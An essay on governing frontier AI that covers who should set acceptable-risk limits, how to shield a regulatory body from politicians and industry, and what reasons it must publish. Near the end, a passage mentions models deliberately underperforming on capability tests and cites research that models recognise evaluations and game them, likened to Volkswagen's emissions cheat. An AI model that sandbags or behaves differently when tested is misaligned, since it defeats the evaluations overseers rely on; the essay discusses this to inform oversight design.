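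None of the companies said what probability of a given level of harm it would accept. Some put figures on the severity of harm, but these can differ widely. xAI set a threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted a harm as severe only if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The gap may partly reflect the different purposes of the two definitions. No public authority had approved either company's figures.

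A score of zero shows only that a framework doesn't mention something. A company might consult people without writing it down, and Stelling and colleagues say they judged documents rather than behaviour. They also assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before its February 2026 rewrite. Still, consultation that nobody can see gives the public little reason to accept the result.

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes the stronger accusation that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic institutions. The paper, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, contrasts this with the views of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk,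 and that it was a sign of autocracy when experts also made the decision.

Their account of the history makes the nuclear industry look somewhat better than it was, since experts proposed many of the safety figures and legislators often supplied only vague wording. Companies also had little choice but to pick some level of risk, because no legislature had picked one. Neither point gives a company the right to keep choosing once a public body is willing to do it.

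### Can legislators set the risk and leave the rest to experts?

Starr's division of labour is also the usual proposal for AI. Elected politicians would decide how much risk the public should bear, and experts would translate that into a capability line. Once a developer has spent billions of dollars on a model, its managers will find reasons to accept the remaining risk. A limit that someone else set beforehand makes this harder, even if the experts' estimates are poor.

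But officials can still make value choices when they settle on an estimate. Suppose the law allows a 1% chance of disaster, and three teams of experts put the chance for a new model at 0.2%, 0.8% and 3%. The median, 0.8%, is below the limit, while the average, about 1.3%, is above it. Officials who choose between the median and the average are therefore choosing whether to release the model. The legislature could specify which to use, but officials would still choose the teams.

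Companies have an interest in underestimating risks. Officials may overestimate them, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely for a delayed medicine.

A company can also argue that its model adds almost no risk if a rival is about to release a similar one anyway. If every company argues this, they can all release dangerous models while each stays within the limit. Deciding whether to accept the argument requires both a prediction about rivals and a judgement about responsibility.

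A fixed limit also takes no account of benefits. A strict 1% limit would allow a model that writes advertisements and has a 0.9% chance of causing a disaster, but forbid one that greatly speeds up cancer research and has a 1.1% chance. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that a company might have good reason to keep a capability line that seems to allow too much risk, if the capability brings substantial benefits. That is sensible, but it means whoever applies the limit must again weigh lives against benefits.

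Legislators could close some of these gaps in the law. They could say whether foreign lives count equally, which harms are another body's responsibility, and whether a company may justify its actions by pointing to its rivals. For a decision that still depends on values, the experts could tell a minister what he or she would have to believe to choose each option. In the earlier example, they would report that restricting the model makes sense only if a disaster would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless restriction. The minister would then have to choose and defend that choice to voters.

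Ministers can't rule on every borderline test result, however. The body could instead score the model twice, counting every doubtful result as a sign of danger the first time and as harmless the second. If the model falls on the same side of the line both times, the testers' values made no difference to the outcome. Otherwise, the body should send the decision back to someone voters can remove.

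## How far should the members be protected from politicians and from industry?

Suppose a legislature makes the biggest value choices itself and asks an expert body to judge which AI models cross the line. A minister who dislikes a judgement can still try to change it by replacing the experts, and a developer can offer them well-paid jobs. Paul Tucker wants officials to have secure posts and a protected budget to guard against political interference. But these protections also make it harder to remove someone who does the job badly.

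### What each protection prevents

Long, staggered terms stop one government from choosing the whole body. The gap between vacancies is the length of a term divided by the number of members. The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors with 14-year terms, so one term ends every two years. If every governor served a full term, a president would not have appointed a majority until the eighth year in office, but in practice many governors leave early.

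A fourteen-year term is probably too long for AI. Somebody appointed in 2012, when the best systems were just learning to label photographs, would have served until 2026. If seven members served staggered seven-year terms, one new member would join each year, and a government would need about four years to choose a majority. Terms should also be non-renewable, because a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it.

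Requiring two authorities to agree on each appointment makes it harder to install a loyalist. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends copying the board that oversees American nuclear weapons facilities. The president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three of the five may belong to the same party. But either authority can leave seats empty. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed civil servants, had too few members to decide cases.

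When each member has one vote, a politician can't change a decision by winning over or replacing a single person. If a committee of nine votes six to three, a minister has to replace two of the majority to reverse the result. Even the chair can be outvoted. In June 2007 the governor of the Bank of England, Mervyn King, voted to raise interest rates and lost five to four.

Members needn't fear punishment for an unwelcome vote if they can lose their posts only for cause, such as misconduct or neglect of duty, and their body's funding lies outside the annual budget. The Federal Reserve pays its own costs, mostly from interest on the bonds it holds. A body that tests AI models would have no such income, so it would need a fee or a grant fixed by law for several years.

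### Turkey after 2019

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey has long argued that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists believe. In 2018 he gained the sole power to appoint the central bank's governor. In July 2019, with inflation at about 16% and the bank's interest rate at 24%, he dismissed Murat Çetinkaya for failing to cut rates. He dismissed the next governor in November 2020. In March 2021 he dismissed the one after that, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised the rate to 19%. Under Ağbal's successor, the bank cut the rate to 14% between September and December, while inflation rose from about 20% to 36%. Inflation passed 85% in October 2022.

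Inflation had other causes besides the dismissals. The pandemic had disrupted supplies, Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the price of the oil and gas that Turkey imports, and the government increased the minimum wage by about half at the start of 2022 and again that July. But the euro area faced the same energy shock, and its inflation peaked at 10.6%. Part of the difference came from the fall in the lira, which lost more than 40% of its value against the dollar in 2021 as the bank cut rates.

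The effect of the dismissals is harder to separate from that of the low interest rates, since Erdoğan could have appointed compliant governors from the start. The best evidence that the dismissals had an effect of their own is that the lira fell by around 8% on the first trading day after Ağbal's removal, before his successor had changed anything.

After the 2023 election Erdoğan chose officials who raised the interest rate to 50%, although they had no more job security than Çetinkaya. A president can evidently have a strict central bank whenever he wants one, but he has more trouble persuading people that it will stay strict. Inflation was still about 31% at the end of 2025.

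### Two American rulings on one day

For 91 years, the US Congress could protect the heads of many regulatory agencies from dismissal over policy. The Supreme Court ended this power in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. President Trump had dismissed two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

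Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to one president. The commission writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies for penalties, so its members use the president's power. Voters can hold the president responsible for how they use it only if he can dismiss them. Roberts also doubted that independence produces neutral experts, because an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. His view is close to Paul Samuelson's principle, except that Samuelson would have accepted control by any elected government, not only by a president.

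The ruling weakens other protections too. No party may hold more than three of the commission's five seats, but a president can now dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Trump has done this, leaving only Republicans, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

On the same day, the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) kept the protection for Federal Reserve governors by five votes to four. Trump had tried in August 2025 to dismiss Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. Roberts, again writing for the majority, held that "cause" must mean unfitness for the post and can't be a pretext for finding somebody "more congenial". Cook was also entitled to see the evidence and reply to it before her removal, and a social media post demanding her resignation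 did not meet that standard. The ruling lets her stay while her case continues, but it doesn't decide whether she did anything wrong, and Trump may try again with a proper procedure.

Roberts justified the exception by history. The first Congress created a national bank in 1791 and kept it largely free of presidential control, and a later Congress did the same with its successor. Alexander Hamilton had wanted the bank's directors to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies". Kydland and Prescott made roughly the same argument, about time inconsistency, nearly two centuries later.

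Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent in Slaughter's case, accused the majority of inconsistency. She agreed that some government work needs protection from political interference, but saw no reason to limit that protection to monetary policy. The Federal Reserve also enforces rules, and Congress has let it seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. If protecting commissioners makes the president's job impossible, protecting governors should too. Justice Clarence Thomas saw the same inconsistency but concluded that the governors should also lose their protection. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

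Sotomayor and Thomas seem right that the two rulings fit together badly. The danger of political manipulation is a good reason to protect a central bank, but it is also a reason to protect other bodies with a commitment problem. The age of the tradition sets central banking apart, but it doesn't show which agencies need protection today. A body that sets the lines for dangerous AI capabilities has no precedent from 1791, but it might need protection as much as the Federal Reserve does.

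### What is left for an American AI body

Congress could create an agency with the power to block an AI model. Its members could have fixed terms, equal votes and Senate confirmation, but the president could almost certainly dismiss them at will. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the closest existing template for regulating rare disasters, has the same problem. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) lists it among the agencies that the dissenters consider exposed. Protecting the new agency's budget from Congress could backfire, because cutting that budget is Congress's best means of resisting a president who can dismiss the members.

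Congress also could not safely give the job to the Federal Reserve. In a footnote, Roberts declined to suggest that Congress could give the Fed new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS* reads this as a prohibition. That goes further than the footnote, but Congress would still risk a lawsuit if it gave the Fed such powers.

Another possibility is a private body under a public agency, like FINRA, the brokers' regulator. The president doesn't employ the private body's staff, so he can't dismiss a tester directly. But a private body with coercive powers needs a public supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before its supervisor, the SEC, had reviewed the decision. Under the reasoning in Slaughter's case, the president can dismiss the SEC's commissioners, who approve FINRA's rules. This arrangement would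 therefore protect the people who run the tests better than it would protect the line itself. Even the testers might lose that protection if the government chose the private body's board. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees company auditors as part of the government because the SEC appointed its members, even though Congress had set it up as a private corporation.

Members have the best chance of real job security if their body only advises. Roberts accepted that not every office carries executive power, and cited an earlier case about powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress could perhaps protect the members of a body that tests models and publishes its findings, but leaves the president or Congress to act on them. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a body. If a statute automatically banned every model that failed the body's tests, judges might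 well decide that the body was using executive power.

So American legislators have to choose between giving a regulator more power and giving its members more protection. The British Parliament can do both with an ordinary law.

### The people who understand the models

Secure jobs don't help much if the members depend on the companies they judge. The Council on Foreign Relations observes that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work in the private sector, and expects them to be the new body's scarcest resource. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery if officials hope for a job in the industry, or if they rely on it for information and gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable.

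Aviation shows how a shortage of expertise can lead to this. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a House committee later concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. Dario Amodei would model his proposed agency on the FAA, although he wants outside organisations to do the testing.

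Some experts work outside the AI companies, and Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from the government's own testing centre and from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research. She warns against treating a good publication record in machine learning as proof of expertise in its dangers. In one survey she cites, most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk, and their familiarity with these concepts strongly predicted how much danger they saw. A board of company engineers and a board of safety researchers could therefore read the same test results differently. Whoever writes the qualifications for membership partly decides where the line for dangerous capabilities will fall, so legislators should write them openly and include both groups.

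The law could also make members sell their shares in AI companies and wait after leaving office before joining one. A Federal Reserve governor who leaves early can't work for a member bank for two years, while one who serves a full term can start at once. An AI body would have good reason to make all its members wait. Such rules would put off some of the best candidates, so the body would have to pay well.

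### Should developers pay for their own regulator?

Industry money could cover those salaries, and the computing power for tests, without an annual budget fight in the legislature. A private body could also change its rules faster than a government department. According to Lawfare, financial regulators have refined this model for nearly a century. Claims Journal (2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised Demis Hassabis's version. Agreement among such rivals suggests they would cooperate with the body, but they may also expect it to be lenient.

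The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry funding with credit ratings before the 2008 crisis, when the banks that created mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate them. The comparison is only partly fair. A bank that expected a poor rating could go to another agency, but a developer could not if the law required everybody to use one body. The developer could still threaten to cut its contribution, unless the law fixed the amount. The Council would let developers pay for shared testing equipment, but none of their money should influence the definition of "safe".

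FINRA tries to limit its members' influence by giving public representatives more seats on its board than the industry. The Council reports a worry about "composition drift", in which public representatives acquire conflicts of interest over time and the board's priorities shift accordingly.

FINRA's record gives some support to both sides. Allen Stanford's $7 billion investment fraud collapsed in 2009, and a review commissioned by FINRA found that at least five sources had warned the organization about him between 2003 and 2005. Its staff hesitated partly because they doubted that they had authority over the products he was selling. But the SEC, a public agency, didn't stop him either, although its examiners had suspected him since 1997.

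More recently FINRA has been loosening its supervision. It now inspects certain firms every six years instead of every four and gives them advance notice, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*. An investor advocate told a House hearing in March that FINRA's rulebook changes were a "path towards securities industry appeasement", as ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026) reports. Most witnesses wanted FINRA to stay independent but under closer SEC supervision. Fewer inspections don't prove capture, since a well-run brokerage may not need many. But some legislators were questioning FINRA's right to exist at the time, so FINRA, though private, faced political as well as commercial pressure to be lenient.

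Closer supervision also has a drawback. Congress greatly expanded the SEC's control over self-regulatory bodies in 1975, after they had fallen short (Cato Institute, 2026). Each new approval the SEC has to give slows these bodies down, and speed was the reason for using them. Loose supervision is worse in one respect, because it leaves a private body freer to shut firms out of the market. Expulsion from FINRA can put a brokerage out of business. If developers needed an AI body's certificate to release a model, the large companies that paid for the body could use it to keep out smaller ones.

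The law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants a standards board that is independent of both the president and the companies, modelled on the one for international accounting. The accounting profession set up its own standards committee in 1973, and Gadinis describes it as a club for its first quarter-century. The SEC then refused to recognise the committee's rules unless it changed. Since 2001 the members of the board that replaced it have worked full-time, given up their ties to firms and been paid by a foundation they don't control. A group of public regulators can veto appointments but not standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use the board's standards.

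This seems the most promising way to keep industry money while limiting industry control, though politicians have still influenced the accounting board. In October 2008, under pressure from European governments, it skipped its usual consultation and let banks reclassify some assets so that they could avoid reporting losses on them. Independent standards also need independent auditors. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million, about half of it for work other than auditing. If AI developers chose and paid their own auditors, a good standard could fail in the same way.

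The accounting board also had government backing. The SEC could force it to reform by withholding recognition, and national laws required companies to follow its standards. An AI standards board would need similar backing, and in the United States that would again mean relying on officials whom the president can dismiss.

### A board for technical questions only

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a narrower body, designed for a possible government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. A regulator of private companies could use the same rules. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the power to forbid training a larger model or using a finished one in certain ways. The board would decide only whether these steps were technically safe. It would have no say over military uses or negotiations with other countries, which would limit its few members'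 power.

The board could approve a new testing method by a simple majority, because it could easily reverse the decision. Decisions that might be impossible to undo, such as putting a new model to use or resuming training after a pause, would need a larger majority. If that meant four votes out of five, a president who had chosen three of the members couldn't get a dangerous model approved with their votes alone, but two overcautious members could block a safe one indefinitely. That risk is reasonable if a wrong approval would do permanent harm and a wrong refusal would only cause delay, but less so if a hostile country is about to finish a similar model.

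But her board would also make a value choice, because it would set the level of acceptable risk, and she admits that worries about foreign rivals could influence its judgement of safety. A legislature could take back the decision about acceptable risk by writing the limit into law.

She published the proposal nine months before the ruling in Slaughter's case. A president could now probably dismiss the two members who were blocking a model. Congress could reduce that threat by requiring four votes in favour even when seats were vacant. The three remaining members could then not approve anything irreversible until the Senate had confirmed at least one replacement.

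## What reasons must the body give, and what if they are dangerous to publish?

Voters can't remove experts whose jobs the law protects, so most democracies give these officials a reason-giving duty, which is a legal duty to explain their decisions in terms that courts, legislators and the public can check. Central banks can meet this duty fairly easily, but it is harder for a body that judges AI models, because a full account of why a model is dangerous could help someone who wants to do harm.

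### What an explanation adds to the data

Suppose a body blocks a model because it completed 62% of a set of hacking tasks and the line is 60%. If the body publishes only these figures, outsiders can confirm that the model crossed the line, but they can't tell why the line is 60%, whether the tasks resemble attacks on real networks, or why the developer's safeguards didn't count. The body has to explain how the score relates to its mandate, for example by arguing that such a model would raise the yearly risk of a major attack above what the legislature tolerates. Critics can then challenge whichever step looks weakest.

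Giving reasons also commits the body to treating like cases alike. If it blocks one model because users could remove the safeguards in a day, it has to block a rival's model with the same weakness or explain the difference. Anthropic complained in June 2026 that its rivals' weaker models could do the same things that had got Fable 5 suspended. If the government had published its reason for that order, anybody could have asked why it had not acted against those models.

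The law professor Jerry Mashaw argues in *Small Things Like Reasons Are Put in a Jar* (2001) and later work that reasons can make power legitimate where votes can't. In his view, a legislature can defend a tax by pointing out that a majority voted for it, but an unelected official can't defend her decisions that way. If she orders a company to withdraw a product and won't say why, she treats its owners as things to push around rather than as people who can judge an argument and dispute it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies a similar test to AI governance by asking whether the people a decision binds could reasonably accept the reasons for it, and secret reasons fail that test almost as badly as no reasons.

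Requiring reasons doesn't stop officials from deciding first and finding their reasons afterwards. A body that wants to please a minister can ask its lawyers to justify the decision on safety grounds. Even an insincere reason limits officials somewhat, because it has to fit the law and the evidence, and they are held to it in the next case. But it gives the public a false account of why they acted.

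Judges sometimes catch officials giving reasons that aren't their real ones. In 2019 the US Supreme Court rejected the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary had said he wanted the data to help enforce voting rights law, but internal documents showed that he had wanted the question long before and had looked for a department to request it. Without those documents, the court would probably have accepted his explanation.

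### What American judges require

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to publish proposed rules, consider comments and issue a "concise general statement" of each rule's basis and purpose. Courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Judges have interpreted these phrases to impose demanding requirements.

One of the most important, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), is slightly older than the Act. Managers had bought shares in their own utility company while it was reorganising. The SEC refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company, because it thought earlier court rulings forbade the exchange. The Supreme Court held that the rulings did not forbid it. The SEC's lawyers also offered arguments based on the agency's experience with reorganisations, but the Court refused to consider them, because an agency's decision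 can be upheld only on the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

The SEC then issued the same order with the better reasons, and in 1947 it won. Justice Robert Jackson pointed out in dissent that neither the order nor the evidence had changed. An agency can clearly still get its way under the rule, but the officials who hold the power must adopt the argument themselves instead of leaving lawyers to invent one in court.

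Agencies must also address obvious alternatives. The highway safety regulator had required new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts, which it expected to save about 12,000 lives a year. In 1981 it dropped the requirement because manufacturers planned to fit nearly all their cars with automatic belts that people could easily detach. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), all nine justices agreed that the regulator should have considered requiring airbags instead. The government brought back a version of the requirement in 1984.

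By the same reasoning, a body that banned an AI model outright would have to explain why it hadn't allowed release to vetted users only. Four of the justices in *State Farm* thought the election of a new president was a good reason for an agency to weigh costs and benefits again. An independent body couldn't use that reason, and would have to use the evidence or its mandate to justify a change of course.

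Judges can enforce these rules without understanding cars or AI. As Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, they can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even if they can't tell whether its answer was correct. He would hold AI systems that help set risk thresholds to the same requirements, perhaps with an accountable person making the final decision. That seems wise, since a language model can write a plausible justification for almost any threshold in seconds.

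But the duty is weaker when an agency chooses not to act. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), American courts have presumed that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. A developer could challenge an order blocking its model, but people endangered by a model the body left alone might have no case. A legislature could partly correct this by requiring the body to publish its reasons for allowing a model as well as for blocking one.

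### The German court and the European Central Bank

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. In an early case under the article's predecessor, Germany had asked to import 450,000 hectolitres of cheap wine for distilling. The European Commission allowed 100,000 and refused the rest, saying little more than that its information showed Europe produced enough. The European Court of Justice annulled the refusal in 1963 because the reason was too vague for Germany to dispute or the judges to review.

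Judges ask for less detail when the decision is a broad policy. In December 2018 the same court upheld the European Central Bank's purchases of government bonds and counted press releases, press conferences and published accounts of meetings as part of the ECB's explanation.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court found the ECB's explanation for its bond purchases inadequate. The ECB had begun the purchases in March 2015 to raise inflation to just under 2%, and they had reached about €2.1 trillion by November 2019. According to the court's summary of its judgment of 5 May 2020, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had merely asserted that inflation was still too low and that no milder measure would work. It had not forecast the side effects or weighed them against the benefits. The judges listed several side effects: governments could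 borrow more cheaply, banks could get rid of risky bonds, savers lost income, and companies that would otherwise have failed stayed in business.

The judges objected that, unless the ECB documented how it had weighed the effects of its purchases, no court could tell whether it had stayed within its mandate. They did not find that the purchases did more harm than good. They also refused to follow the European Court of Justice, whose reasoning they called "simply untenable". It was the first time their court had declared that an EU institution had exceeded its powers.

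The German court could not give orders to the ECB, so it gave them to German institutions. The government and the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, had to press the ECB for a proper assessment. If the ECB's Governing Council did not adopt a new decision with comprehensible reasons within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to stop buying the bonds and arrange to sell those it held.

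The Council discussed the costs and benefits of its bond purchases on 3 and 4 June. According to its published account of the meeting, members broadly agreed that the benefits had clearly outweighed the side effects. MNI's *ECB accounts show debate on PEPP expansion timing* calls the account an "apparent rejoinder" to the German judges, and the Dutch bank ING (2020) noted that the account defended the original 2015 decision as well as the current purchases. Meanwhile, the ECB was preparing to carry on without the Bundesbank and take it to court, according to *ECB hits back at German court challenge*.

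It also let the Bundesbank share papers with the government in confidence. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021), the finance ministry received the papers on 26 June and told the Bundestag the same day that they satisfied the judgment. The government later said it had been reviewing the matter for weeks. Members could read the papers in the Bundestag's Secret Records Office from that weekend, and by the Monday several were no longer classified. On 2 July a broad majority voted that the ECB had done what the court required. Four members dissented in writing, complaining in particular that the papers were in English and partly secret.

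The complainants also asked to see the papers but did not get them, and they lost when they went back to court. The Federal Constitutional Court explained in *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021) that it would not use an enforcement order to review events after its own judgment. It also found that the government and the Bundestag had not done so little that it amounted to inaction, and it declined to decide whether the ECB's new reasoning was good enough in every respect. In *Alliance Citizens Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), a statement from the complainants' side, Bündnis Bürgerwille protested that most of the papers were secret and that even the court had not seen them.

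In June 2021 the European Commission began proceedings against Germany for breaching EU law. According to *The PSPP Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court* (2021), it did so partly to discourage courts in countries such as Hungary and Poland from following the German court's example. The Commission dropped the proceedings in December after Germany formally recognised the primacy of EU law.

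The ECB kept buying bonds throughout, but the judgment made it explain publicly why it thought the side effects were worth accepting, and economists can dispute that explanation. Its 2021 strategy also made proportionality a regular part of its decisions. However, the ECB gave its fullest reasons five years late, and the legislators who could read the secret evidence had less than a week with it before they voted.

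How much an agency must consider and how much it must write down are separate questions. *Discours de la méthode* (2020), a German lawyer's critique, objects that the judges never asked whether Article 296 requires the stated reasons to include the whole weighing of costs and benefits. If it does, the reasons for every large decision would have to be nearly as long as a book.

### Do published minutes change the debate?

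A single statement of reasons can hide how close the argument was. The Bank of England publishes each interest rate committee member's vote on the day of the decision, and transcripts of the meetings after eight years. The ECB discloses less. Its account of the June 2020 meeting mentions "a range of preferences" about how far to expand its pandemic bond-buying before members settled on €600 billion, but does not attribute them to individual members. Most of the members of its Governing Council run national central banks, and anonymity gives them some protection from their governments.

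Publishing a committee's debates could make members prepare better or make them afraid to disagree. An unplanned test began in 1993, when most members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee discovered that staff had been keeping typed transcripts of their meetings. Under pressure from Congress, they agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), found that members then became less likely to voice disagreement with the chair, Alan Greenspan.

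In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to analyse what members talked about, and found both effects. Newer members, who had the most to gain from a good reputation, came better prepared to discuss the economy but conformed more when discussing policy. By their measure of influence, the better preparation mattered more. This is evidence from one committee with an unusually dominant chair, but it suggests that an AI body should publish votes immediately and verbatim transcripts much later, if at all. Votes are also safe to publish even when the reasons are too dangerous to release. If a body clears a model by three votes to two, the public learns that two experts were worried without learning how to build anything dangerous.

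### Explaining takes time

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 16 significant American rules. They took about four years to complete on average, and one took nearly 14. At that average pace, an agency that had started work on an AI rule when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would finish it at the end of 2026.

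Having to give reasons can change what an agency attempts, though it is only part of the cause. Mashaw himself, with David Harfst, found in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that the highway safety regulator largely stopped writing ambitious rules after defeats in court. It turned to recalling defective cars, which was easier to defend before a judge and probably did less for safety. But Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied federal rules in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010) and concluded that procedural requirements did not generally stop agencies from acting, or in most cases from acting promptly.

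An AI body could limit the delay by writing long reasons for its general method and short ones for each model. American law already lets agencies skip the usual public comment period when they have good cause, such as an emergency. A legislature could let the body block a model with a single page of reasons, as long as it published a full explanation within a month.

### When the reasons would help an attacker

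To explain a refusal honestly, the body might have to say that a model corrected a mistake that had stopped most people who tried to make a certain weapon. If the body named the mistake, it would reveal the most useful information the model could provide.

Biologists had this argument after an American advisory board recommended in December 2011 that two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals leave out key details. Health researchers objected that they needed the details to watch for dangerous strains, and no workable system existed for sharing them with only some people. The board reversed itself in March 2012, after seeing revised versions, and both papers came out in full.

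Most of the reasons for an AI capability line are much less sensitive than that. The body can safely publish how much risk the law tolerates, how it weighed delayed medicines against possible deaths, whether it used the median or the average of its experts' estimates, and why it thought the safeguards too weak. These reasons include nearly all the value choices. The body has to withhold mainly technical details about how a model helped. Officials will still be tempted to classify more than they need to, because secrecy also hides their mistakes.

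The body would also have to keep its test questions secret, but for a different reason. Developers who saw the questions might train their models to do badly on them. The body can show developers much of what it hides from terrorists, since developers already know their own models, but it has to hide the questions still in use from both.

### Keeping the tests from the developers

Hassabis wants his proposed standards body to replace its tests regularly, perhaps every three months at first. It would write the early tests in consultation with the companies, and later develop the technical ability to create "held-out" tests, which the companies would not see. These are meant to prevent overfitting, where a model does well on particular questions without having the general ability they are supposed to measure. Hidden questions also guard against a model doing badly on a test despite having the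 ability.

Volkswagen's diesel cars show why he is right to want this. Regulators tested emissions with a standard laboratory procedure, so the company wrote software that detected the procedure and reduced emissions during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the gap by measuring emissions on ordinary drives, which the software couldn't identify as tests.

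But secrecy reduces accountability. A reader commenting on Marcus's *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, which praises the plan, cites Volkswagen and concludes that tests will have to be "opaque and adaptive", which other people will call "unaccountable and corrupt". A developer whose model fails a secret test can't show that a question was badly written or that the marker made a mistake. Hassabis doesn't say how much the body would tell a developer whose model failed. TechCentral expects the body to test models against a published protocol, but the questions could stay secret only if the protocol described the method and left them out.

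Replacing questions regularly would make that compromise easier. If the body used 400 questions and replaced 100 every three months, each would be in use for a year. The body could publish the retired questions that don't help attackers and let cleared staff from the developers inspect the other retired ones. Outsiders would find some of the bad questions, though too late for any company that had already failed the test because of one.

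Hidden questions can leak during the test itself. If a developer runs its model on its own computers, it can record whatever the testers type. Google DeepMind is trying to solve this with cryptographically secure environments, in a pilot announced in August (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). In principle, such an environment lets testers run secret questions on a secret model without either side seeing the other's material. That would protect the questions from the company but would not help the public judge whether they were any good.

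Hiding the questions also doesn't help if the model can tell that it is being tested. Rost cites research in which models recognised evaluations with up to 80% accuracy, and argues that disclosure is no longer a remedy when the system itself is gaming the test. Publishing every question and answer would then show only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. Rost's broader framework relies on one person's ratings of six cases, but this point doesn't depend on them.

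### Showing the reasons to some people and not others

Each of the usual compromises lets the public check something different:

| Arrangement | What the public can check | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons with a closed annex | The risk limit, the main argument and whether the body is consistent | The technical findings in the annex |
| Cleared legislators read the reasons | How they vote and whether they object | Everything they read |
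| Judges read the reasons in private | The ruling and its legal basis, if the court publishes them | The evidence, and whether anybody challenged it properly |
| Delayed release | Eventually, almost everything | The decision while it matters most |
| Published method with secret questions | How the body tests and scores, and any published retired questions | That the live questions are fair and follow the method |

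The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already uses something like a closed annex. Under its public rule, nuclear plants must be able to resist well-trained attackers with inside help, but the commission keeps the number of attackers and details of their weapons secret. It stages mock attacks at each plant at least once every three years and reports to Congress in classified and unclassified versions. Because the outline is public, the campaign group Public Citizen could see that the rule left out attacks from the air and argue in court that it should cover them. The group lost in 2009, but it would have had much more trouble arguing that the number of attackers was too low, because that number is secret.

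Cleared legislators can read what the public can't, but they may not understand it. After a secret briefing on surveillance in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and that since he couldn't consult his staff he felt unable to evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it. He couldn't tell voters about his doubts either. A committee that reviews the body's decisions about AI would need its own cleared scientists, and the right to announce that it disagrees even if it can't say why.

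Judges who read evidence in private are used to weighing arguments, but they do it badly when they hear only one side. From 2006 a secret American court heard only from the government and repeatedly approved the collection of records of most Americans' phone calls. After a leak revealed the programme in 2013, an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled in 2015 that the law the government had relied on had never authorised it.

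Courts can also decline to rely on what they can't test openly. When the Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok's Chinese ownership in January 2025, it said it had used only the public record, not the classified evidence the government had filed. In a Wisconsin case that Rost describes, judges could not examine the secret formula behind a score used in sentencing. They allowed the score, but required written warnings and barred courts from letting it determine a sentence. An AI body could likewise put enough in its public reasons to justify most decisions without the annex.

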